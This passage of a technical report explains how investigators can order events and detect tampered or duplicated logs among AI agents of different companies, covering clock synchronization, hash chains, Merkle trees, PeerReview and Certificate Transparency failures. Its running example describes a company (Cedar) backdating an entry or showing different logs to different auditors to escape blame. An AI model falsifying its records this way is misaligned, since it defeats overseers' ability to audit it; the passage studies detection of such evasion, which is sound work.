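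T2 − T1 is the request's travel time plus the server's offset (positive if the server is ahead). T3 − T4 is the same offset minus the reply's travel time. NTP takes the average of the two:

estimated offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

If both messages take equally long, their travel times cancel and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. If the request takes 90 milliseconds and the reply takes 10, the estimate is 40 milliseconds too high.

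The computer can calculate the total travel time, (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2), which is 100 milliseconds here, but not how it divides between the two directions. Neither travel time can be negative, so the error is at most half the total, or 50 milliseconds. NTP favors exchanges with a short total because they leave less room for error. Repeating the exchange doesn't reveal a constant imbalance, which can occur when traffic takes a longer route in one direction.

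### Clocks that report their own uncertainty

A normal timestamp doesn't indicate how wrong it might be. In 2012, Google engineers described TrueTime, a service in their database Spanner that returns an earliest and a latest possible time instead of a single value. GPS receivers and atomic clocks in the data centers keep the range narrow. Between corrections, each machine widens its range to allow for clock drift. In 2012, the possible error on either side was usually between 1 and 7 milliseconds.

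If the range for one event ends before the range for another begins, the first event came first. If the ranges overlap, the timestamps don't show which event came first. To avoid overlaps where they matter, Spanner chooses a timestamp for a change to the data, then holds the change back until that time has definitely passed everywhere.

Such clocks are now also available outside Google's data centers. Amazon offers its cloud customers a time service and free software, ClockBound, that reports the possible error in the same way. A company whose agents run there could log the error range with each event. Investigators would then know which timestamps they could compare, if the company had logged them honestly.

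Hybrid logical clocks, which Sandeep Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in 2014, need no special hardware. They combine a normal clock with a counter like Lamport's. Each participant keeps the latest time it has seen, either on its own clock or in an incoming message. If its own clock has moved past that time, it uses the clock's reading and resets the counter to zero. Otherwise, it keeps that time and adds one to the counter.

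In the example, Birch's clock reads 14 when it sends the hold, so the hold gets the label (14, 0). Cedar's slow clock reads 8 when the hold arrives, but Cedar has seen 14, so it labels the receipt (14, 1). The payment, at 9 on Cedar's clock, gets (14, 2). Sorting by these labels, unlike sorting by the logged times, puts the hold, its receipt and the payment in the right order.

These labels share the main weakness of Lamport's counters. Alder's payment instruction gets (9, 2) and the hold gets (14, 0), although the two are concurrent. One fast clock also pushes everyone else's labels forward, so the payment appears to have happened at 14 when it happened at 12. Software can refuse messages with timestamps too far in the future, but with a strict limit Cedar would have rejected the hold itself. Several databases, including CockroachDB and MongoDB, use hybrid clocks, but they run on machines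 controlled by one owner, who can have a clock fixed if it is four seconds fast.

### Time from a source that can prove itself

For most of its history, NTP usually ran without checking who had sent the reply. Anyone who could alter the traffic could shift a computer's clock, and therefore every later timestamp in the log.

Network Time Security, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized in 2020, closes this gap. The computer first contacts the server over an encrypted connection, as a browser does with a bank, and receives keys that it uses to verify later replies. An attacker can no longer forge a reply but can still delay one. Delaying messages in only one direction creates an imbalance that NTP can't detect and shifts the estimate by half the added delay. Support was patchy for years, but Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, turned it on by default in October 2025.

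Roughtime, which Google introduced in 2016, can give users evidence to show others that a time server was wrong. The user's computer sends a random number to a server, which returns it with the time, an error margin and a signature. The computer then derives its next number from that reply and sends it to a second server. The second server must have answered after the first, because its signed reply depends on the first one. If it gives an earlier time, by more than the error margins allow, the two replies prove that at least one server was wrong.

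A company could also replace the random number with the hash of a log file (a short fingerprint of its contents). The signed reply would show that the file existed by that time. Cloudflare has run a public Roughtime service since 2018, and the IETF began work on a standard, but the protocol is still far less common than NTP.

These protocols protect a company's clock from tampering by outsiders, but they don't prevent the company from writing false times in its own log. Cedar could receive authenticated time and still record any time it liked for the hold.

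### Correcting the clocks in the example

Investigators who arrive after the harm can't improve the clocks that recorded it. METR, for instance, had to rebuild timestamps when it examined the Hugging Face intrusion. But investigators can still work out the most the clocks could have differed, because no message arrives before it is sent.

Alder's clock is the reference here. It doesn't have to be accurate, because the order of events depends only on the differences between the clocks.

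Alder sent the order at 0 seconds, and Birch logged its arrival at 5. If Birch's clock were more than 5 seconds ahead of Alder's, the order would have arrived before Alder sent it. Birch logged sending the invoice at 9, and Alder received it at 6. If Birch's clock were less than 3 seconds ahead, the invoice would have arrived before Birch sent it. So Birch's clock is 3 to 5 seconds ahead.

The same reasoning works for Cedar. Alder sent the payment instruction at 8, and it reached Cedar at 6 by Cedar's clock, so Cedar's clock is at least 2 seconds behind. Cedar sent the confirmation at 10 by its own clock, and it reached Alder at 14, so Cedar's clock is at most 4 seconds behind.

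The order and the invoice unintentionally form an NTP exchange. Their four timestamps, 0, 5, 9 and 6, give an offset of 4 seconds and a total travel time of 2 seconds, so the offset could be wrong by up to 1 second either way. The estimate is exact here because both messages took one second, but an investigator would not know that and should rely on the range of 3 to 5 seconds.

Subtracting the offsets from the logged times gives these ranges on Alder's clock, in seconds after 10:00:00:

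| Event | Logged time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|
| b3: Birch sends the hold | 14 | 9 to 11 |
| c2: Cedar receives the hold | 8 | 10 to 12 |
| c3: Cedar pays | 9 | 11 to 13 |

Birch therefore sent the hold before Cedar paid, although the uncorrected timeline shows the hold five seconds after the payment. The two ranges meet at 11, but both events could have happened then only if the invoice and the payment instruction had each arrived instantly.

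The ranges for c2 and c3 overlap, but both times come from Cedar's clock, so any correction moves them together. Treating the ranges as independent would discard the best evidence in the case.

Without c2, the correction cannot show that Cedar had received the hold by the time of the payment. It places the payment anywhere up to 4 seconds after Birch sent the hold. The order and the invoice took 2 seconds in total, as did the instruction and the confirmation, so none of those four messages took more than 2 seconds. If the hold also took no more than 2 seconds and the payment came 3 seconds after Birch sent it, Cedar had the hold in time. But the timestamps are also consistent with a payment half a second after Birch sent the hold, and Cedar may well not have received it by then.

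All this assumes that the offsets stayed constant. Normal drift over fifteen seconds is far too small to matter, but a clock correction or a paused virtual machine during that time could shift a clock by seconds, so investigators should also ask for the logs of the time-synchronization software. Drift does matter in incidents that last days. In 1987, Andrzej Duda and colleagues showed how to account for it by plotting the limits from many messages against time. Messages in one direction set upper limits on the offset, messages in the other set lower limits, and any straight line that passes between them is a possible history of the offset. More messages usually narrow the range of possible lines.

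The correction also assumes that the timestamps are genuine. Suppose someone at Cedar has changed the hold's recorded arrival from 8 to 11, as in the earlier example. The corrected arrival is then between 13 and 15, after the payment, and no message arrives before it was sent. The only sign that might make an investigator suspicious is that the hold now seems to have taken between 2 and 6 seconds, longer than any of the other four messages. Cedar could blame a slow network, and the timestamps would not disprove it.

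## Logs that reveal tampering and double histories, 1991 to 2010

An ordinary log file keeps no trace of its earlier contents, so someone at Cedar could change the time of the hold from 8 to 11 without being detected. Between 1991 and 2010, researchers found ways to detect such changes, and then to catch a company that keeps two different logs. Their methods use hash functions and, in most cases, digital signatures.

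A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Anyone can compute the hash of a file, but in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. If Cedar changes the 8 to an 11, the hash of its log changes completely, and anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. After signing a hash, Cedar can't credibly deny having signed it unless someone else had its secret key.

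### Timestamps in a chain

This line of work began with documents rather than logs. An inventor may need to prove when they first wrote down an idea, and a laboratory notebook with sewn, numbered pages makes it hard to insert a backdated entry without visible damage. Changing a digital file leaves no such damage, so Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital substitute for the notebook's protection.

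The simplest timestamping service keeps a dated copy of every document, but it can then read everything and needs a lot of storage. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, clients send only a hash of the document. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate, so it doesn't have to store anything. A dishonest service could still sign a false date to help a client.

To prevent that, they made each certificate depend on the ones before it. Each certificate contains its number, the time, the client's identity and the hash of the document. It also repeats the time, client identity and document hash from the previous certificate, and adds a hash of the previous certificate's link to the one before it. The service then tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a date can ask the next client for its certificate, which should contain the hash of the disputed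 document, and can then continue to the client after that.

The service can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. It can't backdate one either, because other clients already hold the certificates that should contain its hash. The service could cheat only by fabricating a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) recounts that Surety, a company that has used these ideas since 1995, has printed its current hash in the New York Times. This makes fabrication much harder, because a forger would also have to alter the old newspapers.

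Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version with no central service. The document's hash determines, in effect at random, which other clients must sign and date it. If half of all clients were willing to lie and the scheme required 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion hashes, on average, to find one that led only to clients willing to lie.

A timestamp of this sort shows that a document existed by a certain time, but the document may be much older. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), one can prove that something was made after a given moment by mentioning in it an event that nobody could have predicted, and before a given moment by using it to cause an event that others can observe.

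Messages between companies can establish both the earliest and the latest time a log entry could have been written. An entry that contains Birch's signed hold can't have been written before Birch signed the hold. If Cedar sends someone a hash that covers the entry, the entry can't have been written after that message was sent.

A hash chain applies the same idea to a log. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it, so changing the entry for the hold's arrival (c2) also changes the hashes of the payment (c3) and the confirmation (c4). Cedar could quickly recalculate all of them, so the chain helps only after one of the later hashes has left Cedar's control. If Cedar's software had attached the latest hash to the confirmation, Alder would have a copy, and Cedar could no longer alter the entry for the hold's arrival without contradicting it.

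### Entries made before a break-in

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses a machine that works as intended until an attacker takes it over. The attacker will want to erase traces of the break-in, and the machine may only occasionally be in contact with a server its owner trusts.

When the log begins, the machine and the server share a secret key. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for the first entry, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and destroys the old one. It does the same for every later entry. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who finds the current key can't work out the earlier ones. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements with valid tags. The server can recompute every key from the first, so it will detect the gap when it next receives the log. A special closing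 entry prevents the attacker from truncating a finished log and passing it off as complete.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once an attacker takes over a machine, it logs whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also acknowledged that an attacker might leave the old entries alone and log a fake break-in hours after the real one. Investigators therefore can't be certain from the log that a machine was still uncompromised at a given time.

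The method is poorly suited to a dispute in which the log's owner is the suspect. Cedar's software generates or receives the first key, so Cedar could keep a copy and rebuild the entire log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warns that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

An extension near the end of the 1998 paper is more useful here. Two machines that don't trust each other exchange the current hashes of their logs, and each enters the other's hash in its own log. Neither can then rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's record. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind electronic wallets that pay each other and only occasionally connect to a bank terminal. Agents from different companies are in a similar position, but they may never connect to anything like the bank.

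### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A hash chain is slow to check because, to prove that an old entry belongs to a log, the log's owner has to supply data for every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at about 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, which earlier systems had mostly used for data that doesn't change.

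Say Cedar's agent moves on to other work and its log grows to eight entries, c1 to c8. Cedar hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes these in neighboring pairs, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and the other four give h56 and h78. Hashing these in pairs gives h1234 and h5678. Hashing those two together gives the root, a single hash that depends on every entry and its position. Cedar signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a signed tree head.

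Birch now wants proof that the hold's arrival (c2) is in the log. Cedar supplies the entry and three hashes, h1, h34 and h5678. Birch checks them as follows:

1. It hashes c2, which gives h2.
2. It hashes h1 and h2 together, which gives h12.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together, which gives h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 and h5678 together and compares the result with the root that Cedar signed.

If they match, c2 is the second entry in the log that Cedar signed. A different entry in that place would lead to a different root. This short list of hashes is an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

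An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, so Birch may also want to know whether Cedar has rewritten anything since an earlier version. Suppose Birch has the tree head Cedar signed just after the payment, when the log had three entries. The root at that point was the hash of h12 and h3 together, following the usual way of handling an incomplete tree.

Cedar supplies h12, h3, h4 and h5678. Birch combines h12 and h3 and checks the result against the old root. It then builds h34 from h3 and h4, h1234 from h12 and h34, and the new root from h1234 and h5678. If both roots match, the first three entries are the same in both versions, because the same h12 and h3 went into each. The four hashes form a consistency proof, which Birch can check without seeing any entries.

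Crosby and Wallach added a way to search the log. Each entry has a label, such as the name of the other company or the amount of a payment, and each hash in the tree also covers a summary of the labels below it. If the labels were right, an investigator could ask for all of Cedar's entries about Birch and verify that Cedar hadn't withheld any that were in the log. The summaries make the proofs larger.

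The prototype could add 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, which is more than most agents would need. The main obstacle is getting the log checked. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a log's owner knows nobody will ever check a particular tree head, the owner can change the entries behind it. Someone outside the company therefore has to collect the tree heads and demand the proofs.

### Cedar keeps two logs

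A Merkle tree protects only the integrity of recorded entries, so it doesn't show whether an entry is false or whether Cedar left one out. Cedar can also maintain two trees with different histories.

The day after the payment, before anyone has complained, Cedar gives Birch a log with four entries: the payment instruction at 6, the hold at 8, the payment at 9 and the confirmation at 10. When a regulator later asks for the log, Cedar supplies one with the payment at 8 and the hold at 9. Each version has its own tree and signed head, and valid proofs for all its entries. The regulator's version also agrees with the logs of Alder and Birch, and the clock correction in the previous section would not expose the swapped order.

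Birch and the regulator will each find nothing wrong if they check only their own copy of the log. When they compare tree heads, they find that Cedar signed two different roots for a log of four entries. An append-only log has only one root at any size, so the two heads prove that Cedar equivocated. The heads total at most a few hundred bytes, and anyone with Cedar's public key can verify them without seeing the logs. They don't show which version is true, or whether either is.

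If the regulator's log had a fifth entry, the roots would differ even if Cedar were honest, so the two heads alone would prove nothing. Birch and the regulator would have to ask Cedar for a consistency proof. Cedar could not produce one, but it could delay its answer, and a missing answer is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures.

Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who receives a tree head to pass it on at once to independent auditors, who compare the heads they receive. The owner can instead publish each head where everybody sees the same one, as Surety did with its hash. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, points out that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates that the next section covers, uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe.

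### What it costs to keep two histories apart

A few years before Crosby and Wallach, *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) addressed how long a double log can survive if people don't compare copies. The paper considers a file server whose operator may be malicious, and defines a property called fork consistency. Under this property, if the server hides even one user's change from another user, those two users can never again see each other's changes without detecting the deception.

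In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004), Li, Krohn and colleagues described a working system with this property. One reason for their work was a 2003 break-in at Debian, which develops a free operating system. Debian had to stop work for several days while administrators checked its code by hand.

They explain the idea with a deliberately inefficient design. The server keeps a list of everything users have done, and each user signs the whole list when adding to it. Before signing, a user's software checks that the user's own last action is still there. Suppose the server hides Ann's latest change from Bob, and Bob then adds an action of his own. Ann has signed a history that includes her change but not Bob's action, and Bob has signed one that includes his action but not her change, so neither history extends the other. Ann's software will reject any list without her change,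 and Bob's will reject any list without his action, so the server has to keep showing them separate histories from then on.

SUNDR itself replaces the full list with vectors that count each user's actions, much like those described earlier. In the attack, Ann signs (3,1) and Bob signs (2,2). Each vector has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, so the server must have shown the two users different histories, which an honest server would not do.

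The server can still deceive Bob if Ann makes a change and goes offline for good, since he has no way to know she was ever online. Li and colleagues suggest adding a trusted machine that updates one small file every five seconds. If two users can both see its updates, the server can't have been showing them different histories for more than the last five seconds.

Keeping two histories would be hard for Cedar if it dealt with Birch and the regulator every day through the same log. It would have to put every new entry in the right version, and one mistake would reveal the fork. In a single dispute, keeping two histories takes almost no effort, because Cedar shows each party one log, once, and may never deal with either again.

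Other researchers tried to prevent double histories instead of detecting them. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* credits Chun and colleagues with coining the word "equivocation" for lying in different ways to different parties, and with proposing a small trusted memory to stop it. In 2009, *TrInc*, by Levin, Douceur and colleagues, reduced the trusted hardware to little more than a key and a counter that never goes down. The device signs a statement tying each message to a counter value, and never signs two statements for the same value.

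If Birch and the regulator accepted only tree heads with such a statement, and the counter had to equal the size of the log, Cedar could not produce two different heads for the same four-entry log. But Birch and the regulator would have to trust the device's manufacturer and make sure that Cedar was using only one device. Cedar could still leave the hold out of the log, since the counter applies only to what it signs.

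### PeerReview: a commitment with every message

In 2007 the PeerReview system combined signed hashes, cross-checking and a test of whether each participant had behaved as it should. It is the closest precursor of the methods that agents need. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes a setting where no single party can monitor the whole system, and the administrators of its parts may be competitors reluctant to share information.

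*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives each participant its own log, protected by a hash chain. Whenever two participants exchange a message, each also gives the other a signed commitment to its log entry for that message and all earlier entries. The commitment contains the entry's position in the log and the hash of the chain at that point.

In the example, Birch enters the hold in its log as entry 3 and sends it with the commitment. Cedar checks the signature, enters the hold in its own log as entry 2, and replies with an acknowledgment that contains a commitment for that entry. Cedar's entry has to include Birch's commitment, so Cedar can't invent messages that Birch never sent. Birch now has Cedar's signed confirmation that the hold is the second entry in Cedar's log. If Cedar later gives a regulator a log with the payment in second place, the acknowledgment shows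 that Cedar had committed to a different second entry.

Each participant has a set of auditing peers, other participants that check its log, so Birch doesn't have to notice this by itself. (Haeberlen and colleagues call them witnesses.) Everyone who receives a commitment from Cedar forwards it to Cedar's auditing peers. From time to time, each peer takes the commitments with the lowest and highest positions and asks Cedar for all the entries in between. The entries must form one chain that matches every other commitment the peer has received, which Cedar can't supply if it keeps two logs.

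Cedar's auditing peers also search its log for commitments from other companies and forward each one to the auditing peers of the company that signed it. Otherwise Cedar could protect a partner by withholding the partner's commitments.

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the checks with a server that has ten units of storage to lend but grants five to one client and eight to another. Each client sees a normal reply, and they could tell that the server has promised thirteen units only by combining what they know. If the server keeps a separate log for each client, the commitments don't fit one chain. If it keeps a single log, the chain is in order, and detecting that the server promised too much takes a further step.

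### Replaying the log

For this step, each auditing peer has a reference copy of the program that the participant is supposed to run. The peer starts it from a saved state, feeds it the inputs recorded in the log, and compares its outputs with the recorded ones. With ten units available, the reference copy would never grant thirteen. The mismatch and the signed log entries are evidence that anyone else can check by replaying the log.

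This works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise, an honest program could cause a mismatch by making a different random choice, and the company that runs it might be wrongly accused.

Programmers can often remove the randomness or record it. If a program uses a random-number generator, the saved state can include the generator's starting number, so the replay produces the same sequence. The log can also record the time of each event if the program reads the clock, and the order in which jobs finish if several run at once. For one of their tests, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux file system, partly because it chose at random where to store data. Language models usually choose their words partly at random too, which makes agents much harder to replay.

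The replay also revealed bugs in the email system that Haeberlen and colleagues tested. Some errors depended on exact timing, so they appeared in either the original run or the replay, but not both. The developers confirmed several of them. A failed replay is therefore evidence of a fault, but not necessarily of dishonesty.

### What PeerReview guarantees

Haeberlen and colleagues call a participant correct if it follows the protocol, which includes running the right program. PeerReview distinguishes between exposing a participant, which requires proof of misbehavior, and suspecting it, which only requires that it has failed to answer. Their guarantee has two parts:

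- **Completeness.** If a participant never acknowledges a message from a correct one, every correct participant eventually suspects it for good. If a participant breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct one through some chain of messages, every correct participant eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty participant among those that sent the offending message or passed on its effects.
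- **Accuracy.** No correct participant ever exposes another correct participant, or suspects one forever.

As worded, the completeness guarantee allows the original offender to escape. If Alder sent Cedar an improper instruction and Cedar covered for Alder, Birch might obtain proof against Cedar alone. The guarantee also has no deadline, because messages can take any amount of time to arrive.

Several conditions apply. The programs must be deterministic, and a message must eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying. Each participant needs a key tied to a single identity, so that a company can't escape blame by changing its name. Each participant must also either be correct or have at least one correct peer auditing it. If Alder and Birch audit Cedar, and Alder would lie to protect Cedar, its supplier, then detecting Cedar's faults depends on Birch. If the auditing condition fails, faults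 can go unnoticed, but this doesn't lead to false accusations.

A participant that doesn't respond is harder to deal with than one that lies. If Cedar doesn't acknowledge the hold, Birch sends it again through the peers that audit Cedar, and they suspect Cedar until it accepts the message, which it can do at any time. So Cedar could receive the hold at 11, leave it out of the log, pay at 12, and then enter the hold and acknowledge it. Its log would show the payment first, and every commitment would match. Haeberlen and colleagues accept this limit because a slow network can make an honest participant look the same.

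PeerReview can't verify information from the outside world either. In the paper's example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and the replay accepts the report like any other input. PeerReview also can't flag behavior that the reference program allows. If a storage system lets users contribute any amount of space, including zero, someone who contributes nothing is following the rules. Similarly, if Cedar's reference program pays on Alder's instructions and ignores holds from sellers, Cedar would pass the audit even if it had received the hold well before it paid.

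### Tests and costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file server, an email service without a central server, and a video streaming system in which viewers relay the stream to one another. They deliberately introduced faults into two of these systems.

In the email service, three computers that held all the full copies of a stored item responded that it didn't exist. This could have continued indefinitely without PeerReview, which let the other participants expose the three computers after their first false response and restore the copies from a backup. It worked even though the computer that had stored the item and the one that requested it were never online at the same time.

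In the video system, one of 100 viewers tried to receive the stream without passing it on. When it refused completely, the others exposed it and cut it off. When it passed data on only after a challenge from its auditing peers, it received most of the video in time but had to send more data than an honest viewer.

The table gives some of the measured costs, on hardware of the time.

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
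|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 0.078 milliseconds | 1.624 milliseconds |
| File server's capacity, with two auditing peers per server | Full | About one third |
| Email traffic per participant, with five auditing peers each | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

Most of the added delay in the first row comes from making and checking signatures. The twentyfold slowdown amounts to about 1.5 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that waits a second or more for its model. Capacity falls to a third because every server has to replay the work of two others as well as do its own. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone the replays and regain nearly all of their speed.

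Auditing traffic rises quickly with the number of participants. To catch every fault, each participant needs enough auditing peers that at least one must be sound, and the traffic between them grows with the square of the number of auditing peers. Assuming that 10% of participants were faulty, Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could grow to about 130 participants on home internet connections, or to more than 10,000 if users accepted a chance of about one in a million of missing a fault. Three companies would be far below either limit.

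Each participant's email log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or roughly 125 GB a year, which was inexpensive to store even then. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least several months, because evidence of a fault may otherwise surface only after the relevant entries are gone.

Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle for companies, because auditing peers see the inputs and internal state of the program they check. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving anything sensitive, such as secret keys or private text, out of the part that PeerReview covers, which for a payment agent could exclude most of what matters.

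### Recording a whole machine

PeerReview requires changes to the program it checks. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running the program unmodified in a virtual machine. The software running the virtual machine records every outside input, such as network messages and clock readings, and the exact point at which each arrived. An auditor can then supply the same inputs at the same points to an identical virtual machine and check that it sends the same messages.

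Their example is the multiplayer shooting game Counterstrike. Each player's ammunition count exists only on that player's own computer, so Alice can't tell from Bob's messages whether he has altered his copy of the game to give himself more bullets. If he has, a replay with the genuine game would run out of bullets and stop matching the messages he sent.

In the same way, Birch cannot see whether the hold or the payment came first inside Cedar. A replay could show whether Cedar's genuine software, given the recorded inputs, would have read the hold before it paid. But Cedar controls the computer that runs the virtual machine, and could have kept the hold from reaching the virtual machine until the payment had gone through.

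## Certificate Transparency: public append-only logs in use since 2013

Cedar could keep two logs because nobody outside the company regularly collected its tree heads. Outsiders have regularly collected tree heads since 2013 in Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites. It is the largest use of append-only logs so far, and its operators discuss their accidents in public.

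### Forged certificates and signed promises

When a browser connects securely to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every website.

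In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of certificates with its keys. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The forged certificate was discovered only at the end of August, after a user in Iran asked about a browser warning. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the breach led to Certificate Transparency. Google engineers designed it, and the IETF published the specification in 2013.

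The system doesn't stop an authority from issuing a forged certificate. It is meant to let the owner of the domain find out:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to a public log.
2. The log's server immediately returns a signed promise to include it, called a signed certificate timestamp.
3. The authority puts the promise into the final certificate and gives that to the website.
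4. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the promises and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
5. Within the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours, the log's operator adds the entry to a Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.
6. Monitors, which are services run by companies or by domain owners themselves, download all new entries, check that each tree head extends the last, and look for certificates that the domain's owner never requested.

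Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* explains why browsers accept a promise instead of demanding an inclusion proof. With one new tree head a day, a website would have waited 12 hours on average for its certificate, while authorities were used to issuing them in seconds. Authorities also had little to gain from logging, since it doesn't protect their customers from other authorities' mistakes. Promises made it easy enough for them to take part. But if a dishonest authority and dishonest logs work together, a browser will accept a certificate that never appears in any published tree.

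### What the logs caught

In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec at first reported 23 test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs. Symantec then counted another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

Google (2015) asked Symantec to explain why its own investigation had missed the certificates that Google found. It also announced that it would require all certificates Symantec issued from June 1, 2016 to support Certificate Transparency. Until then the requirement had covered only "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority checks the applicant's identity more strictly. Google thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner. After further violations, browsers stopped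 trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

The Symantec case is encouraging for investigators of agents. Symantec was under suspicion, searched its own records and reported too little. Outsiders could correct it because they had a record that Symantec didn't control.

Chrome extended the rule to every authority for certificates issued after April 30, 2018, according to Google. Browsers can enforce the rule only for certificates they are shown, so Google also required authorities to log all their certificates. According to DigiCert, a large authority, they had to start by June 15, 2026, and log both the preliminary and final versions.

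### Missed deadlines

The maximum merge delay sets a limit on waiting, which Chandy and Lamport's model of messages lacks. Once that delay has passed, a signed promise without a matching log entry is evidence that the log's operator broke the rules.

On October 16, 2016, Aviator, one of Google's logs, was late adding certificates it had promised to add. According to *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016), a few heavy users had submitted certificates faster than the log could process them, and a safeguard against flooding didn't start when it should have. The time between promising to add a certificate and adding it, normally about an hour and a half, reached 26.2 hours.

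Chrome's team then had to decide whether to punish another part of Google. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome pointed out that the breach could have hidden a forged certificate for only 2.2 extra hours. Several participants feared that a strict penalty would discourage other organizations from running logs. Ben Laurie, one of the system's designers, argued that nobody could always comply, since a flood of submissions forces an operator to fall behind or turn some away. Sleevi disagreed, because the rules allowed a log to be unavailable 1% of the time.

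Sleevi (2016) reported in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Chrome decided not to disqualify Aviator, but that Google's log team agreed to close it to new certificates to avoid any appearance of favoritism. Sleevi considered a late entry forgivable, but not a split view. If anyone later found that Aviator had promised an entry that was missing from its final tree, Chrome would treat that like a split view.

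A worse delay occurred in January 2022. In the discussion *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, reported that DigiCert's CT1 log had been a week late in publishing about 1,800 entries. The promises for those entries were valid all week, but monitors could not see the certificates. A deadline helps only if somebody holds the promise, notices the missing entry and can impose a consequence.

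### A stolen key and a flipped bit

On May 2, 2020, an attacker broke into the server that managed DigiCert's CT2 log, using a newly published flaw in a program called Salt. The server was reachable from the open internet and had access to the log's signing key. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the attacker, who was busy running other software on the server, probably hadn't noticed the key. DigiCert had no proof of this, so it treated the key as compromised.

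Someone with the key could sign promises bearing any date for certificates that never enter the log. But they couldn't change what was already in the tree, because monitors had copies of earlier tree heads. Rowley therefore proposed trusting the log only up to the last head signed before the break-in.

Chrome's team chose a later cutoff and accepted promises dated up to the moment the log closed, about a day after the break-in (O'Brien, 2020, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*). An earlier cutoff would have made legitimate certificates fail without protecting anyone, since each certificate also needed a promise from another log still in good standing. O'Brien added that Chrome treats nearly every log incident as intentional, because it can't tell malice from accident.

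A signature shows that someone had the key, but doesn't reliably show when they used it. If someone steals Cedar's key, or Cedar claims that someone did, investigators can tell the old entries from possible forgeries only by using tree heads that others already hold.

The Yeti 2022 log failed without an attack. On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded its first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), on Ayer's blog alt-c, describes how he traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066 and flipped each bit of its hash in turn until one version matched the tree. A single bit had changed before the operator signed the head, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

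The operator couldn't repair the log and had to close it. A repair would have required a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can find in practice, and the operator couldn't replace a tree head it had already published. Andrew Ayer noted on a mailing list that the promise for the damaged entry also looked broken, because anyone who checked it would search the tree for the correct hash and not find it.

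Websites kept working because their certificates also had signed promises of inclusion from other logs. A company that keeps its agents' records in a single append-only log has no other log to rely on. One flipped bit could make that log look tampered with and leave the company unable to prove that it didn't alter the records.

### An accidental double history

In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (November 2020), Ayer reported that a log had produced two irreconcilable signed tree heads (STHs) about two hours apart. One covered 228,935 entries and the other 455,962, but the larger tree didn't extend the smaller one.

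The same evidence would convict Cedar of equivocation. But Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, attributes that year's two inconsistent logs to an operator that had connected a test log to the production system's data. Two contradictory heads therefore prove that the operator signed incompatible histories, but proving intent requires other evidence.

Ayer counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025:

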